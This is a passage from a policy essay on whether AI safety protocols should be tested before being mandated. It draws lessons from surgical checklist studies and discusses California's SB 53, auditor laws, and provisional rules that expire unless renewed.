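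The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff who know that researchers are watching may take more care. Chance and selective publication can also make a method look better than it is. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist and three had significantly more. If only the six had published their results, readers would have seen only improvements. The same could happen if AI companies each tested their own protocol and published only favorable results, though this is an inference from a study of surgery.

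Later evidence is more favourable. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two randomised trials, both flawed. In an Indian trial with 700 patients, deaths and some complications fell but the overall complication rate did not. In a Norwegian trial, five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order, and complications fell. But the researchers left out the quarter of operations in which staff had not followed it, which probably made the checklist look more effective.

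*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, another review, reports a study of more than five million patients in Scotland. The study linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, with no similar improvement among other patients. The checklist was part of a wider safety programme, so it may not account for the whole fall.

Prior testing therefore did not guarantee the result at scale, and the first disappointing result at scale was not conclusive. The decision example assumed that a trial is never wrong, but real organisations may keep an ineffective protocol because an early study overstated its benefits, or drop a useful one because people used it badly. An AI protocol that works for newly trained volunteers could disappoint in the same way once every developer has to use it.

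### What developers can change and what legislators can change

AI companies can revise their own frameworks whenever they like, and often do. This makes it easier to drop a failed protocol, but equally easy to drop one that works and keeps producing unwelcome findings. In the original example, a company that dropped a quarter of its useful protocols after the first year would lose 6 points, whether or not it had tested them before adoption.

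California's SB 53 requires developers to follow a published safety framework, but it does not specify which standards or methods the framework must contain (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer can change its framework but must publish the new version. If a trial showed that a risk matrix misled boards, a company could therefore replace it without waiting for the legislature.

Compliance is harder to check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

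*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

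This is close to adopting protocols now and testing them while they are in use. But disclosures and incident reports can show only that a protocol missed something. Validating the protocol against outcomes would also require a comparison group.

Singer and colleagues expect California's early choices, such as how detailed a framework must be, to shape its management of AI risk for years. Detailed requirements can lock in a method. If developers must complete a risk matrix, they have less room to adopt a better method than if they must only explain how they judge risk. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws based on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a poor choice in one state could spread to others.

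California is moving towards firmer rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes one law that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and another that sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on making independent verification mandatory. Two months later his office announced next steps on compulsory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

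A compulsory protocol would be slower to remove than a company's own. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that a faster change needs a two-thirds vote, a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. A bill to withdraw a failed protocol would normally face the same delay. In the original example, a legislature that always dropped failed protocols but took an extra year to do it would expect 22 points, compared with 24 from testing first. Adopting now may therefore be the better choice for a company but not for a legislature, even if they agree completely about the protocol.

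### Adopting a protocol provisionally

A legislature could avoid much of that delay by writing the removal into the original rule. For example, a hypothetical provisional law requiring developers to prepare safety cases for powerful models would include an expiry date, a duty to collect data, and a rule for withdrawal.

The requirement could lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons. A failed protocol would then not stay in force just because nobody acted to remove it, as it could under a permanent rule. But useful protocols could lapse too. If the trial in the example is inconclusive half the time and the rule then lapses, adopting now yields 14 points instead of 18. The regulator could avoid some of that loss by allowing one short extension when the evidence is unclear.

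The data have to include a comparison, which developers could provide by introducing safety cases in stages and recording every reviewer's forecasts. The regulator would also need to check how carefully people used the protocol. In Ontario, reported compliance was near-perfect, so researchers couldn't tell whether the checklist itself was weak or people were using it poorly.

The regulator should set the rule for withdrawal before any results arrive. It could decide how much improvement would justify the cost of safety cases, and withdraw the requirement only if the trial makes an improvement of that size unlikely. Withdrawing every protocol that fails to show a statistically significant benefit would be a mistake, because small trials often miss real benefits. Ontario would have abandoned its checklist under that rule. Someone with no stake in the protocol should analyze the results.

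The main objection is that people will not take a temporary rule seriously. A company may hesitate to train reviewers or hire auditors for a requirement that could end in two years, and may do the minimum until then. If half-hearted use halved the protocol's benefit in the first year while false assurance did as much harm as before, that year would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10, or −1 point. Adopting now would then yield 23 points, which is worse than testing first. Poor compliance would also spoil the trial, because a good protocol would look like a failure.

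Penalties can reduce this problem. A rule that expires in two years can be fully binding until then, and the duty to assess and reduce risk can be permanent even if the required method expires. A company that neglected its safety cases would still face a penalty, and it would know that another duty would replace them. Ontario's experience also suggests that an open-ended requirement does not guarantee careful use.

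Penalties do not remove the incentive to lobby. Companies that find a protocol expensive or embarrassing will have a fixed date on which to argue against renewal, and they will hold most of the data. Reviewers should therefore send the regulator their predictions as soon as they make them, before anyone knows whether the results will favour the protocol.
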